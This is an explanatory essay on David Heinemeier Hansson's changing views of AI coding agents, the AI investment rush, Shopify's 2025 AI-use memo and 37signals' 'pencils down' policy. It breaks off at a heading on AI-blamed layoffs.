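# David Heinemeier Hansson on AI hype, corporate AI mandates and layoffs

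## Hansson's background and criticism of the AI investment rush

David Heinemeier Hansson, known as DHH, is a Danish programmer who created Ruby on Rails, a web framework (ready-made code for building websites that store and retrieve data) used by Shopify, GitHub and Airbnb. He is also co-owner and chief technology officer of 37signals, a software company that makes the project management tool Basecamp and the email service HEY. He has written four books on work and business with Jason Fried, the company's chief executive and his business partner of some 25 years: *Getting Real*, *Rework*, *Remote* and *It Doesn't Have to Be Crazy at Work*. He now also writes and gives interviews about the money and fear around artificial intelligence (AI), the claims companies make for it, orders that staff must use it, and layoffs that executives blame on it. His opinion of AI as a programming tool rose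 steeply after Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4.5 model on 24 November 2025, so the date of each remark matters.

37signals is small on purpose and, by Hansson's account, very profitable. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DHH*, an interview from mid-2025, he says he spent 400 hours programming the first version of Basecamp in 2004, when the company had four people, and that the product has since brought in hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. He likes a staff of 50 or 60. The default team is one programmer and one designer working on one feature, because with each extra person the team spends more of its time talking instead of building. He says *Rework* was partly meant to give entrepreneurs permission to stay small, when most of them had learned to see a small company as a step toward a thousand employees.

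### A company without investors to please

When Fridman asked how a company that makes a lot of money avoids growing, Hansson's first answer was to refuse venture capital, the money that investment funds put into young companies in return for shares. He argued that outside investors don't get the daily satisfaction of building the product, so they want the largest possible financial return. For a venture fund, that means a company worth a billion dollars or more. In business software, he said, founders usually get there by neglecting small customers and using a big sales force to chase very large ones, and they end up with a thousand staff and a job they no longer enjoy.

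One outside investor, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, bought a stake from Hansson and Fried personally. Each of them got a few million dollars, and none of the money went to the company. Hansson calls this a vaccine because it made them comfortable enough to turn down bigger offers. He more or less concedes that it also makes his advice easier for him to follow than for a founder who still worries about paying rent.

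He takes a similar view of competitors. In Basecamp's early days, people kept asking whether he was petrified that Microsoft would put a thousand programmers on the same idea. He wasn't, because he thought a thousand people would build the kind of software that a thousand people build, which would be a different product. He adds that being about 24 may have helped. This view leads easily to distrust of an investment boom, in which companies spend largely because their rivals are spending.

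### Terms

Some of the vocabulary in this debate is loose, so it helps to fix it.

- AI hype: claims about what AI does, or soon will do, that go beyond what anyone has shown at the time.
- AI mandate: an instruction from a company's leaders that employees must use AI, often with consequences for performance reviews or hiring.
- Over-hiring: taking on more staff than the work needs, here chiefly by technology companies in 2020 to 2022.
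- AI washing: blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes.
- Autocomplete: the earlier form of AI coding help, which suggests the next lines while a programmer types.
- Coding agent: an AI system that takes a task and then writes, runs and tests code by itself.
- Vibe coding: building software by telling an AI what one wants, with little or no reading of the code.
- Token spend: what a company pays for AI use. Providers bill by the token, a small piece of text, and count both what the model reads and what it writes.
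- Peak programmer: Hansson's 2026 bet that demand for trained programmers has passed its highest point.

### The Slack post of May 2024

Hansson criticized the AI investment rush in a short blog post of 17 May 2024, *Paranoia and desperation in the AI gold rush*. He wrote that he had never seen so much paranoia in technology about missing the next big thing, and that companies seemed less excited by AI than "petrified that its going to kill them". He left open whether they were right to be afraid, but called the desperation that followed incontestable.

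His example was Slack, the workplace chat service owned by the business-software company Salesforce. As Hansson described it, Salesforce had just announced that it would train Slack's AI models on customers' private messages, files and other content by default, and customers who objected had to send a specially formatted email to a feedback address. Hansson guessed that Salesforce could not beat OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at collecting public knowledge, so it would collect confidential knowledge instead, such as product strategies, financial projections and unannounced layoff plans. He imagined a chief executive starting to type a notice that 30% of the staff must go, and Slack filling in the rest from what five competitors had written in the same position. He expected more such breaches of trust wherever they offered even a slight advantage.

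The complaint about the default is the strongest part of this. Companies use a chat service on the understanding that outsiders won't see their messages, and requiring an email to opt out puts the work on the people whose messages are at stake. This is true whatever Salesforce's motive was.

The claim about fear has much less support. Hansson qualifies his account of the motive with "presumably", and he cites no one at Salesforce. Even without any panic, a firm might want customers' data simply because it improves the product, and might choose an opt-out because few people would opt in. The layoff scene is satire, and its plausibility depends on what kind of model the company trains. A model that writes text could repeat a confidential phrase to a stranger, while one that only ranks search results is much less likely to, and Hansson doesn't distinguish between them. One company's policy is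 also weak evidence about a whole industry. In addition, 37signals sells Basecamp, a collaboration tool that could benefit if customers lose trust in Slack.

Two years later, Hansson still thought individuals were foolish to fear missing out. In the second interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DHH* of August 2026, he said that a programmer who had spent the past year hiking in the Himalayas could catch up with the state of the art in two weeks. But his view of companies had changed. He now described large software firms as supertankers, with management and processes built for a time that no longer exists, and he thought computing platforms were open to challenge for the first time in about 40 years. If he is right, some of the executives he mocked in 2024 had good reason to be frightened, though that would not excuse what he accused Salesforce of doing in response.

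### What he has said about the money since

In mid-2025 Hansson told Fridman that the world was "probably at peak AI future hype". He thought expectations were so high because so much of the technology was real, but he warned against extrapolating from early progress. He pointed out that aviation went from the Wright brothers to jets in about 40 years, and that anyone who assumed this pace would continue would have expected trips to the stars. Airliners, he said, have instead changed little since the 1950s.

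By August 2026 he was using the Wright brothers to make nearly the opposite point, that the world can change very suddenly. He still allowed that language models might level off eventually, but he had seen no sign of it. He thought this explained the extraordinary sums being invested: "the more billions are poured in, the more intelligence comes out". He was referring to the scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers add computing power and data.

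That comes close to a defence of the spending, but more intelligence per billion dollars is only a technical result. Investors also need to know whether they will get their money back, which depends on how much customers will pay for the intelligence and how soon a rival offers the same thing for less.

Hansson said little about the financial side of the rush. He mentioned the AI laboratories' trillion-dollar valuations only in passing, to explain why they need products simple enough for billions of people. He also compared the sleepless mood of San Francisco to that of the dot-com boom, the mobile boom and the original gold rush. In more than five hours of conversation, he gave no opinion on whether AI companies were worth their prices or whether a crash was coming. He didn't discuss valuations in the 2024 post either. His criticism of the rush is about motives and conduct, and neither source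 supports quoting him as predicting a financial bubble.

### Token spend

He is much more specific about what AI costs its users. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2026, he described giving several models the same job. Omarchy, the Linux-based operating system he develops, has an animated screensaver that ran on a slow Python program, and he wanted an exact copy in Rust, a faster programming language that he doesn't know. Anthropic's Fable model wrote a plan and did about two-thirds of the work before he used up his subscription's allowance, and Anthropic's Opus 5 finished it. He then gave Fable's plan to cheaper models. The figures are his recollections, at per-token prices.

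| Model | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable, then Opus 5 | just under 45 minutes | about $550 | finished |
| OpenAI's Sol | about 1.5 hours | about $46 | finished |
| Grok 4.6 | not given | about $55 | finished |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 hours 45 minutes | about $23 | finished |
| OpenAI's Luna | not given | not given | failed |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | not given | not given | failed |

The comparison somewhat favors the cheaper models, since they started from a plan that Fable had already worked out. Translating an existing program is also a fairly easy test, because the original shows exactly what the copy should do. Even so, the most expensive successful run cost more than twenty times as much as the cheapest.

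Hansson concluded that even $550 would have been very cheap, since he would have needed about nine months to learn enough Rust to do the job himself. He didn't pay that sum because he has a flat-rate subscription, which he called "a crazy bargain". He had bought a second one that morning after using up the first. This is less encouraging for investors, because if a customer can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens on one job under a flat fee, either the list price is far above what the tokens cost to produce or the provider is subsidising its heaviest users. Hansson didn't say which he thought was the case.

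Hansson said that tokens are still scarce for anyone without an unlimited budget, so keeping code well organised is still worthwhile for now. Agents, like people, can change such code more cheaply because they don't have to work out the whole system again each time. He also said that AI labs earn just as much from tokens that customers waste.

This fits how 37signals has always treated costs. According to the notes for the 18 March 2026 episode of the company's REWORK podcast, Fried and Hansson talked about keeping costs low to preserve their freedom, and about independence as an alternative to endless growth. According to the notes for the 1 July 2026 episode, they discussed how AI changed the way the company built Basecamp 5 and how it had to adjust its process for the sake of its code. The notes credit both men jointly, but the remarks about token prices and scarcity are Hansson's alone.

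### How a bubble and a useful technology can coexist

Hansson's enthusiasm for coding agents in 2026 doesn't really answer people who think AI is a bubble, because a bubble is about prices. *Is the AI industry in a bubble* defines a bubble as a period when assets cost far more than their long-term fundamentals justify. If all the profits a company will ever pay out are worth $100 a share in today's money and buyers pay $300, they will lose two-thirds of their money when the price falls to $100, even if the product does everything its makers promise.

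Competition can create the same gap. In his Rust test, Hansson got months' worth of skilled labour for the price of a dinner, and several firms could have supplied it, so most of the benefit went to him. In August 2026 he was delighted that so many laboratories could reach the frontier or get close to it, though he admitted that he didn't fully understand how they did it. The number of competitors should worry shareholders who invested expecting one or two of those laboratories to dominate.

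By then, investors were also making the distinction. Fortune's *When the music stops* (2026), an investor's opinion piece from February, argues that the market has indiscriminately given AI companies huge premiums, but also that "the long-term potential of the technology is massive". It also warns of circular investing, in which suppliers such as the chipmaker Nvidia put money into their own customers. If the customer spends that money on chips, the supplier records a sale that it has in effect funded itself, and demand looks stronger than it is. Smith (2025) had already written in *Everyone’s wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop* that the comparison with the dot-com years was impossible to ignore.

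Hansson said in mid-2025 that Amazon's finances around the dot-com boom and bust had looked ridiculous to him. He recalled that the company was losing enormous sums and that the market hated it. Bezos kept going and was right, while many people who bought internet shares at the top in those same years were wrong about the same technology. Anyone, including Hansson, should therefore be careful about what they conclude from a fall in AI shares. It would suggest that investors had paid too much, but it wouldn't settle whether the tools can do the work that Hansson now gives them.

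## Hansson's test of AI hype against programming work

Hansson judges AI coding by giving a model a real problem in a real code base and asking whether he would keep the result. He can check this himself, whereas his 2024 post about the gold rush dealt with other companies' motives, which he could only guess at. He described the test most clearly in 37signals' *AI Revisited*, an episode of the REWORK podcast from early January 2026. He said that in early 2025 he checked in every month and tried each new model this way. He saw promise but didn't want to keep any of the work.

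This test is harder to pass than checking whether the code runs. In the same episode, Hansson described asking five models to build a connector for MCP, a standard that lets AI systems use other programs' tools. Each model took between two and a half and about six minutes. To his astonishment, all five connectors worked, but he kept none of them because they lacked the fluid interface he wanted. He used their best ideas to produce his own version, much faster than he could have done without them. The test's obvious weakness is that it depends on one very experienced programmer's taste, mostly in Ruby web applications.

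### 2025: good for questions

In *Coding should be a vibe!* (13 May 2025), Hansson called AI "a superb pair programmer". He talked to language models all day to look things up, clarify concepts and ask stupid questions. But he would "retire before permanently handing it the keyboard".

Part of his reasoning concerned his enjoyment of programming, not the quality of the models' code. He enjoyed writing Ruby, the language in which he built Rails, more than any other part of his job, and for most of his career he had refused to move up into management. He didn't want to become the project manager of a group of AI programs. He suspected that vibe coding appealed to other programmers partly because their languages and frameworks were so unpleasant.

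Hansson thought writing code might one day become a hobby without economic value, like keeping horses. He made no forecast, though. He wouldn't bet against the models, but he didn't think anyone knew how far they would advance.

### The turning point in November 2025

The AI help that Hansson rejected in 2025 was mainly autocomplete, which kept interrupting him in his text editor while he was still thinking. A coding agent works in the terminal, the window where programmers type commands. The model proposes a command, and a surrounding program called a harness runs it and returns the output to the model, which chooses the next step. An agent can search the web for documentation, change a file, run the tests, see which ones fail and try again. Because it can correct many of its mistakes before anyone looks at the code, a programmer is more likely to keep what it writes.

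Hansson said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2026 that he had tried Claude Opus 4.5 two days after its release on 24 November and found its code uncannily close to what he would have written. He wasn't sure it was much smarter than Opus 4, the model he had used that summer. He thought the bigger difference was that it could use tools and check its own work.

In one of his examples from January, a bug in the latest version of Rails produced a strange result whenever Hansson opened a Rails console, and he didn't feel like investigating. Opus 4.5 attached a debugger, discarded about two hypotheses, found the change that had caused the bug and wrote a patch that Basecamp could use in the meantime. Hansson thought he could perhaps have done this himself in a few hours, but he wouldn't have done it that day.

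Other programmers noticed the change too. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reposted in February. This is an impression, not a measurement, but Karpathy had no need to defend Hansson's record. Programmers differ on the exact date. Thorsten Ball, who works on the coding agent Amp, thought the change came with Google's Gemini 3.

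### Two statements in January 2026

In *Promoting AI agents* (7 January 2026), Hansson wrote that agents could now make "production-grade contributions to real-life code bases". They had helped him fix small bugs, finish substantial features and draft major new ones. On the podcast that week, he said that their work was often 80% finished and that he usually did the rest himself.

But Hansson was "nowhere close" to the people who boasted online that agents wrote more than 90% of their code, at least if he kept his standards for quality. Pure vibe coding was still only a dream for his professional work. Anyone who had believed the pitch that programmers were about to lose their jobs would be disappointed.

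Nine days later he seemed to take much of this back. Slashdot's *Ruby on Rails Creator Says AI Coding Tools Still Can't Match Most Junior Programmers* (2026) reported that he still considered AI code worse than that of most junior programmers he had worked with. He compared the tools to a flickering light bulb, which gives moments of clarity and then goes dark. He also said that humans had written 95% of the code for Fizzy, 37signals' new app for organising tasks on a board.

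The remark came from a Next Token podcast interview recorded before the post. Ball, one of the interviewers, admitted in a mid-January newsletter that they should have released it right after recording, and that Hansson seemed to have shifted at least slightly since then. In early February, Ball linked to Hansson's advice to 37signals employees on using agents and said it came roughly six weeks after the interview, which suggests the interview was recorded around the second half of December.

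The two statements also overlap more than the headline suggests. According to Video Highlight's summary of *DHH: Why AI Isn't Writing My Code (Yet)*, Hansson told the interviewers that every developer at 37signals used AI daily, and that it was very good at filtering security reports. He thought then, as he did on 7 January, that it was premature to predict the end of programmers. The Fizzy figure mostly describes older tools, since the company had already launched the app. The main change was in his opinion of the agents' code. Ball remembered him insisting that agents couldn't write code he liked, but by 7 January he thought they could, under supervision.

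If Ball's dates are about right, Hansson still ranked AI below junior programmers several weeks after Opus 4.5 came out, although he now remembers being amazed within two days. He may well have been amazed but still unconvinced. Either way, his settled judgment changed later than the November date he gives implies.

### Omarchy and Basecamp 5

By April, when Hansson appeared on The Pragmatic Engineer's *DHH’s new way of writing code*, he had what the programme called an agent-first workflow. By August he had released Quattro, the latest version of his Omarchy operating system, with all its new code written by agents. He told Fridman he had reviewed the shape of all that code and read the critical parts line by line, but hadn't looked at much of the interface code.

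Over three months Hansson merged more than 1,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Many came from people who weren't programmers or who worked in other fields, and agents did much of the screening. Tens of thousands of people downloaded Quattro within days. As an experiment, he went further with Omawrite, a small C++ program he now uses to write his essays, and never read any of its code.

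Basecamp 5 went less well. In February, during the final push, 37signals let its designers add features by vibe coding. Hansson said each pull request could perhaps be justified on its own, but together they "destroyed the architecture of the system", and people had to clean it up by hand. A program's architecture is how it divides work among its parts. A change can pass every test and still put logic in the wrong place, and after a few dozen such changes, further changes become slow and risky.

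It's hard to say which difference between the projects mattered most. In Omarchy, one person with decades of experience decided what went in, while several designers were adding to Basecamp. Basecamp 5 also builds on code the company began in 2013, as Hansson explained in On Rails' *DHH* in June. The trouble with Basecamp came in February, before the summer's models came out.

Hansson thinks the quality of the models mattered most. FastTube's *DHHが語る「手書きコードの終わり」とエージェント時代のRails* (2026), a Japanese summary of his September talk, reports that after the Basecamp trouble, 37signals concluded that the technology wasn't ready and that only programmers should handle the code. Hansson now called that conclusion clearly wrong, because the plan would probably have worked with Fable, which Anthropic released in June. He may be right, but he reported no second attempt with the designers. Quattro is also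 a weaker counterexample than it looks, because people usually discover bad architecture when they try to change a program later, and Quattro was only a few days old when he praised it.

### "Pencils down" in September 2026

Hansson opened the Rails World conference in Austin on 23 September 2026 and announced that 37signals had gone "pencils down" a few weeks earlier, so its staff no longer ordinarily write code by hand. They may still do so when an agent fails, but they should treat the failure like a bug and then repair the "factory" that caused it. Hansson hadn't written any code for about five months, and he said he had retired as a professional programmer. Norman quotes him in *What About Rails?* as saying that handwriting code is "no longer an economically productive enterprise for the vast majority of programmers".

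His main example was the email service HEY. 37signals is replacing the web version with six native apps, each made for one type of device, and rebuilding the server in Rust. Hansson finds Rust hideous but doesn't mind it if he never has to look at it. He reported that the new server needs 99% less processor time and 95% less memory. Those savings don't measure the agents' skill very well, because Rust is much faster than Ruby and the new server no longer has to produce web pages. The agents made the rewrite practical to attempt. The six apps were only about a week old at the time.

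He also said he had written 150,000 lines of code in August, compared with about 30,000 per year before language models. He granted that line count is a poor measure and that Rust code takes many lines.

Hansson said in the talk that new models disappointed people from February to May, and that some seemed to be getting worse, until Fable arrived in June. So even after the November turning point, there were months when he could reasonably have doubted that progress would continue.

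Hansson then predicted that what was already true for most programmers and companies would be true for "virtually all" of them by the end of 2026. He had asked who in the room still wrote a significant amount of code by hand each week, and about five people raised their hands. Croll (2026), in *Look at all the things he's not doing*, puts the audience at 1,200 and describes the Rails community as tinkerers and early adopters. A poll of such people is weak evidence about programmers at a bank or a hospital.

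### Replies from programmers

Several of Hansson's critics are themselves enthusiastic about agents. Croll had just reviewed and shipped 21 bug fixes in one day and thought Hansson was "directionally right", but complained that he hadn't explained how to get from models writing good code to programmers not needing to care about it. Tarkhanov (2026), in *Living in the Weimar era of Ruby*, also accepted that AI would write the code, but objected to a headline speaker telling a community of enthusiasts that he no longer cared. Tagwerker (2026), in *DHH, AI, and the Future of Rails*, disagreed with Hansson about Rust and about treating code as a black box.

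Norman was more doubtful about the results, arguing that the tools still make all kinds of mistakes and that judging software only from the outside works for small apps and easy problems, provided that a person checks the results. 37signals makes simple products that sell on design and marketing, so its success with agents may not carry over to harder software. That fairly limits what Hansson can infer from his own company. However, Norman, Tarkhanov and Tagwerker all earn money from Rails work, so they have their own reasons to resist a talk that played down the framework.

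In intertwingly's *Pencils Down, Notation Up* (2026), the programmer Sam Ruby tried to measure what people give up when they stop keeping readable code. He used a compiler to translate Campfire, 37signals' chat program, from Rails into C, a much lower-level language. The Rails version is about 60,000 tokens, short enough for an agent to read in full, while the C version is about 4 million. The word "boosts", the name of one feature, appears on 20 lines of the Rails code and 1,220 lines of the C. An agent changing that feature would have far more code to search in C, and the extra tokens would cost money.

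The comparison exaggerates the gap, as Ruby partly concedes, because the C file includes the whole framework and the Rails count doesn't. The C file is also compiler output, and an agent writing Rust from scratch would produce much shorter code. Ruby could even see why Rust made sense for HEY's mail server, where the new version can be checked against the old one. But the basic point holds, and Hansson made a version of it himself in August when he said that well-organised code saves scarce tokens.

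### Three separate claims

Quotations from Hansson are easy to misuse because people mix up three claims: that AI is useful to programmers now, that it will soon replace them, and that its long-term course is predictable.

| Date | Useful now? | Will soon replace programmers? | Long-term course predictable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2025 | Yes, for questions and advice | No | No |
| About December 2025, published in January | Yes, for learning, debugging and filtering reports | No, premature | No |
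| 7 January 2026 | Yes, for production code under supervision | No | No |
| August 2026 | Yes, for all the new code in some projects | Uncertain | No, though he expected much more progress |
| 23 September 2026 | Yes, for all routine coding at 37signals | Handwritten code yes, people who make software no | No in principle, but he made a forecast for December |

Hansson judged AI more useful at each step. He also came to separate the question of whether AI would replace programming work from whether it would replace programmers. In August he told Fridman that the mechanical part of programming was under threat, but that cheaper software might create demand for more people to build it, and that the employment figures were unclear. His "peak programmer" bet is about jobs and goes further than his Rails World talk did.

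He has been least consistent about prediction. In January he said that nobody knew whether language models were near their limit or five minutes from a breakthrough. In September he joked that any prediction would be out of date in 20 minutes, and then made a forecast for the whole profession with a deadline about three months away. His evidence came from his own company, a few others and a friendly audience. The forecast was bolder than the boasts about 90% that he had criticised in January.

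### Whether Hansson changed or the tools did

Hansson told Fridman in August that he had "the same opinions" as the year before. He still disliked autocomplete and liked chatbots as tutors, but agents were something new.

Hansson's test has considerable merit. He had tried the tools repeatedly and reported that he didn't want their code, and when that changed, he said so within weeks. Karpathy's account supports him on the timing. Hansson had also refused to bet against the models in May 2025, so it would be unfair to treat his earlier remarks as a failed prediction that AI would never write good code.

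But the May post was also about what Hansson enjoyed. He didn't want to give up writing Ruby even if something else could do it, and a better model doesn't remove that objection. *El 11S para los artesanos del software* (Muñoz, 2026) contrasts Hansson's first Fridman interview, in July 2025, where he described programming as a literary, almost poetic act, with his later refusal to read what his agents write. In August, Hansson admitted that he had been "rather skeptical", and that nine months earlier he would have called his present way of talking "AI psychosis".

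Hansson's test also changed. In January, he kept code if he had read it and found it good enough to sit beside his own. With Omawrite and the new HEY server, he keeps it if the program does what he wants, whatever the code looks like. He was "nowhere close" to 90% in January and at 100% by the summer, so part of that increase comes from better models and part from his no longer judging the code itself.

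His best defence is economic. He told Fridman that he had sweated over every line for 25 years because clean code was cheaper for people to change, and that this matters less if agents make the changes. That is a coherent reason for dropping the old standard, but he called it an open question how far that standard still matters. The argument also leaves out the pleasure of writing code, which in May 2025 he gave as his reason for not wanting to stop. In August he said that 25 years of it had been enough and that he wanted to see something new, which is a change in what he wants rather than in his view of what the tools can do.

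## Company orders to use AI and the Shopify memo

In the spring of 2025, when Hansson still wrote his own code by hand, the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify told all its employees to use AI. Tobi Lütke, its co-founder and chief executive, sent staff a memo in late March and posted it on X on 7 April. According to Tom's Hardware's *Shopify CEO*, Lütke said he posted it because it was already leaking.

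Shopify's memo, titled *Reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation at Shopify*, made effective use of AI a "fundamental expectation" of every job. AI was to dominate the prototype phase of projects, when teams build a rough version to learn from. Performance and peer reviews would include questions about AI use. Before asking for more staff or resources, teams "must demonstrate why they cannot get what they want done using AI". The rules also applied to Lütke and the other executives. Employees could decide for themselves how to learn, and the company gave its developers Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Employees were "welcome to try" opting out, but Lütke couldn't see that working.

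Most of this is about how people work, but the last rule is about how many people the company hires, so the objections to it are different. An engineer who loves the tools may still resent having to argue for hiring a much-needed colleague.

### What Hansson said about it

Fortune (2025) opened its report with the hiring rule, which Hansson also cited on the Lex Fridman Podcast in July 2025 while discussing whether programming would survive as a career. He allowed that cheaper software might increase demand for it, but said that big companies "are not hiring like they were five years ago" and that they didn't expect to need many more programmers. He said Lütke had "controversially" asked everyone at Shopify who was considering a hire whether AI could do the work, and called him "further ahead on this question than I am". Hansson wanted to use AI more and could see it making 37signals more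 productive, but he wasn't ready to hand an agent a whole project.

Hansson neither approved of the memo nor objected to it. He brought it up as a sign of falling demand for programmers, and his word "controversially" describes how people received it. "Further ahead" is a mild compliment, since it implies that he was heading the same way. He didn't mention the performance reviews or the general duty to use AI. He also made the hiring rule sound gentler than it was, because asking oneself a question is much easier than showing a manager that AI can't do the job.

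He was franker on the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2026, when he recalled reading the memo and thinking it "seems a little much". He disliked the tools then and couldn't see what the excitement had produced. So his doubt was about the tools, and he raised no objection to a chief executive giving such an order. He was recalling this 16 months later, as part of a story about how Lütke had been right.

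### The board seat

Hansson was a Shopify director throughout this period. Shopify (2024) announced his appointment on 19 November 2024, and Shopify's *Board of Directors* still listed him in late November 2026. Directors seldom criticise their chief executive in public, so his neutral tone in July 2025 is weak evidence of what he thought. His later admission suggests that he was being polite. He didn't mention his board seat when he brought up the memo, though listeners would have found it useful to know. He probably didn't help write the memo, since he remembers his reaction on reading it.

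In *Joining the Shopify board of directors*, Hansson (2024) wrote that he had already known Lütke for more than 20 years, that Shopify employed a third of the Rails core team, and that the company was "without a doubt the most generous benefactor" in the Rails world. By August 2026 Lütke was also helping with Omarchy. These ties are relevant when Hansson praises Lütke's foresight, but they don't discredit his change of mind about agents, which rests on his own work with them.

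### Do people need an order?

Lütke's case for the mandate is mostly about learning. He had already invited everyone to tinker with AI, and many did, but he decided the invitation was "too much of a suggestion". He argued that people learn to use AI well only by using it a lot, and that many give up when their first prompt disappoints. Review questions would get colleagues to give each other feedback. He added that employees of a company growing by 20–40% a year must improve at least as fast. He offered little evidence. He wrote that he had seen colleagues get "100X the work done", but gave no example a reader could check.

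The technology blogger Anil Dash replied on 30 April in *"AI-first" is the new Return To Office* (Dash, 2025). He remembered offices adopting spreadsheets, email and the web without anyone filling in forms to show they were using them. He argued that capable people will pick up AI tools if the tools are as good as their promoters say. He suggested that companies vet some tools, let staff choose whether to use them, and ask for feedback. He made the same complaint about Duolingo, the language-learning company, whose chief executive said that AI wouldn't replace employees but still put AI use into performance reviews.

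Dash also thought that chief executives wrote these memos mainly to impress one another and their investors. That is a guess about their motives, and Lütke sent his memo to staff first. Dash also claimed that AI is probably the wrong tool for people who are great at something. That was reasonable in April 2025 but is much less convincing now, because Hansson, an expert programmer, says that agents make him far better at his job.

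On the main question, however, Hansson's history supports Dash's view. Like the people Lütke worried about, he had tried AI coding and gone back to his old ways. He didn't install Claude Code until September 2025, about six months after its release. Then the models improved in November, and he changed his habits within weeks without anyone ordering him to. He told Fridman he had heard that the same thing happened at Shopify, where employees finally had time over the Christmas break to try the new agents and were amazed. This is hearsay, but if it's true, a better model and some free time did more to win those employees over than eight months under the mandate.

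Hansson has said that a programmer could make up a missed year in two weeks. In June 2026 he told On Rails, a podcast for Rails developers, that a file of instructions written for agents three models earlier would now make the agents' work worse. If skills go out of date this quickly, Shopify's early practice was worth less than Lütke supposed.

Lütke could reply that Hansson isn't a typical employee, because he co-owns his company and can spend a day on an experiment. A manager may not tolerate an afternoon of failed prompts from someone with a deadline unless senior management has ordered staff to use AI. I find this the best argument for a mandate, but it supports giving people time and permission to experiment more than grading them on their use of AI.

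Forrester, a research firm that sells advice on the subject, took a position between the two in *What You Can Learn From Shopify’s CEO’s Memo On Workforce AI*. It praised Lütke for setting out a vision and for having staff learn on the job and from each other. But it objected to "reflexive" use, because skilled users also know when not to use AI, and it thought self-directed learning works less well than an organised programme.

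People graded on AI use can also meet the requirement by producing more text and code, whether or not anyone needs it. By September 2026 Lütke was complaining about something similar. 华尔街见闻's *电商巨头：绝大部分企业都用错了AI*, a Chinese report on a podcast interview, quotes him on "slop grenades", Shopify's name for AI output that employees pass to colleagues without reading it. He thought most companies were using AI wrongly. About half of Shopify's pull requests now start from conversations in the company's chat, where an agent called River works only in public channels so that junior staff can see how senior staff use it. Spreading skills this way is closer to what Dash wanted than adding a question to reviews. Lütke didn't blame his memo for the slop, and the report gives no evidence that the memo caused it.

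### The hiring rule

Forrester objected to the hiring rule on the grounds that nobody can prove a negative. That's a little too strong, since a team can try AI on the work and show that the results were unusable. But a manager can always answer that a better prompt or the next model would have worked, and the memo doesn't say how much evidence is enough. The existing staff have to cover the work in the meantime.

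In the memo, Lütke defended the question only by saying it could lead to "really fun discussions and projects". A better defence is that managers should compare any new hire with the alternatives, which now include AI. Shopify was already holding down its headcount. According to Forrester, it had 11,600 employees in 2022, 8,300 in 2023 and 8,100 at the end of 2024, while the company grew by at least 21% a year. Nearly all of the drop in headcount came more than a year before the memo.

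Hansson may well sympathize with the hiring rule, though his usual reason for keeping a company small has nothing to do with AI. When he eventually came to praise Lütke's mandate, he praised the duty to learn about AI and didn't mention hiring.

### A professional obligation

Hansson gave that praise in the June 2026 On Rails interview, after the host, Robby Russell, asked about employees who can't experiment freely because they have work to ship. Hansson answered that good programmers always make time to learn, and that it is "a professional obligation of every programmer to take this revolution seriously", which includes learning where the tools still fall short. He also thought "organizational license" was important, and credited Lütke with mandating attention to AI before Hansson or most of the industry had caught up.

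So by then he approved of at least part of the mandate. But he described it as an instruction to "pay attention", and Shopify asked for much more than that in the memo.

Hansson described a professional obligation to study AI tools. A programmer could meet it and still reject the tools, as Hansson had in 2025. A company order to use them takes away some of that choice, just as a hospital's prescribing target takes away some of a doctor's choice about a new drug. Hansson said he respected people who were productive without AI, but he warned that anyone who wanted to be employed had better pay attention.

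The difference between a duty and an order is smaller when the boss is the one describing the duty. Hansson said in the same answer that the best people at 37signals were embracing AI "full on", and an employee who heard that would have little doubt about what the company wanted. A duty can also take up more of workers' free time than an order does. Hansson mentioned people who occasionally spend a weekend experimenting, whereas Shopify made AI part of the working day.

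To explain why AI agents do worse with overly detailed instructions, Hansson told Fridman in August 2026 that programmers write worse code when "mandated to do things that are against your better judgment". The same reasoning could apply to a programmer whose employer insists on AI, but Hansson didn't make that argument.

### The rule at 37signals

In June, 37signals was using AI for prototypes much as Lütke's memo had asked Shopify to. Designers and project managers built working versions of their ideas with agents, and the company usually didn't merge the code. Hansson recalled spending a week or two on a feature in Basecamp's early days before Fried tried it and said it didn't work. Now the company could find that out before a programmer spent any time on it.

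The "pencils down" policy that Hansson announced in September is also an AI mandate. It is stricter for programmers than Shopify's, because Lütke told employees to use AI but didn't tell them to stop writing code. Like Lütke's hiring rule, it makes AI the default and requires a reason for using human work instead. komagata (2026), in *Rails World 2026 DHHキーノートの日本語要約*, a Japanese summary of his keynote, mentions no link between the policy and performance reviews or hiring.

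Hansson defended the policy by saying that it only recognised what was already happening. FastTube reports him saying that people would have thought he had a screw loose if he had announced it two or three months earlier. Lütke, by contrast, was trying to create a habit that many of his staff didn't yet have. A rule that most people already follow is easier to justify but achieves less, and Hansson's word is the only evidence of how willingly his staff had changed how they worked.

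### Why large companies gain less

Fridman asked in August 2026 why established programs such as Photoshop weren't improving much faster if agents were so capable. Hansson replied that writing code is rarely what slows a team down, and that a product manager, some designers, a vice-president and a chief technology officer all want a say, partly to justify their jobs. He had made his own biggest gains on Omarchy by working with the agents directly.

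He also thought most organisations lack the ideas and taste to improve their products, so faster coding mostly lets them build more bad ideas. His example was Microsoft, which has had enormous programming capacity for decades but, in his view, hasn't produced compelling software to match. This example shows at most that having many programmers isn't enough to make good software. He added that companies had had capable agents for only about six months, which wasn't long for people to adjust.

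Even if coding gets much faster, the approval layers could keep releases slow. If a hypothetical feature takes ten weeks from proposal to release and programmers spend two of those weeks writing code, making the coding ten times faster saves 1.8 weeks, and the feature still takes 8.2 weeks.

Hansson didn't apply any of this to AI mandates, but it implies that a company that orders everyone to use AI and keeps its approval process will see only a small part of the possible gain. The company may also create new work. Hansson told On Rails that a team going from five pull requests a week to 50 would have more trouble with reliability even if each one were half as likely to cause a problem. On those figures, the team would have five times as many problems.

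In his September talk, Hansson, who is one of Shopify's directors, praised the company for rewriting its Shop app as native apps with a team of about six, according to FastTube. That fits his argument, since a large company can avoid the problems of size by giving a small team a job and leaving it alone. The example doesn't show whether the 2025 memo helped.

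## Whether AI is a cover story for layoffs

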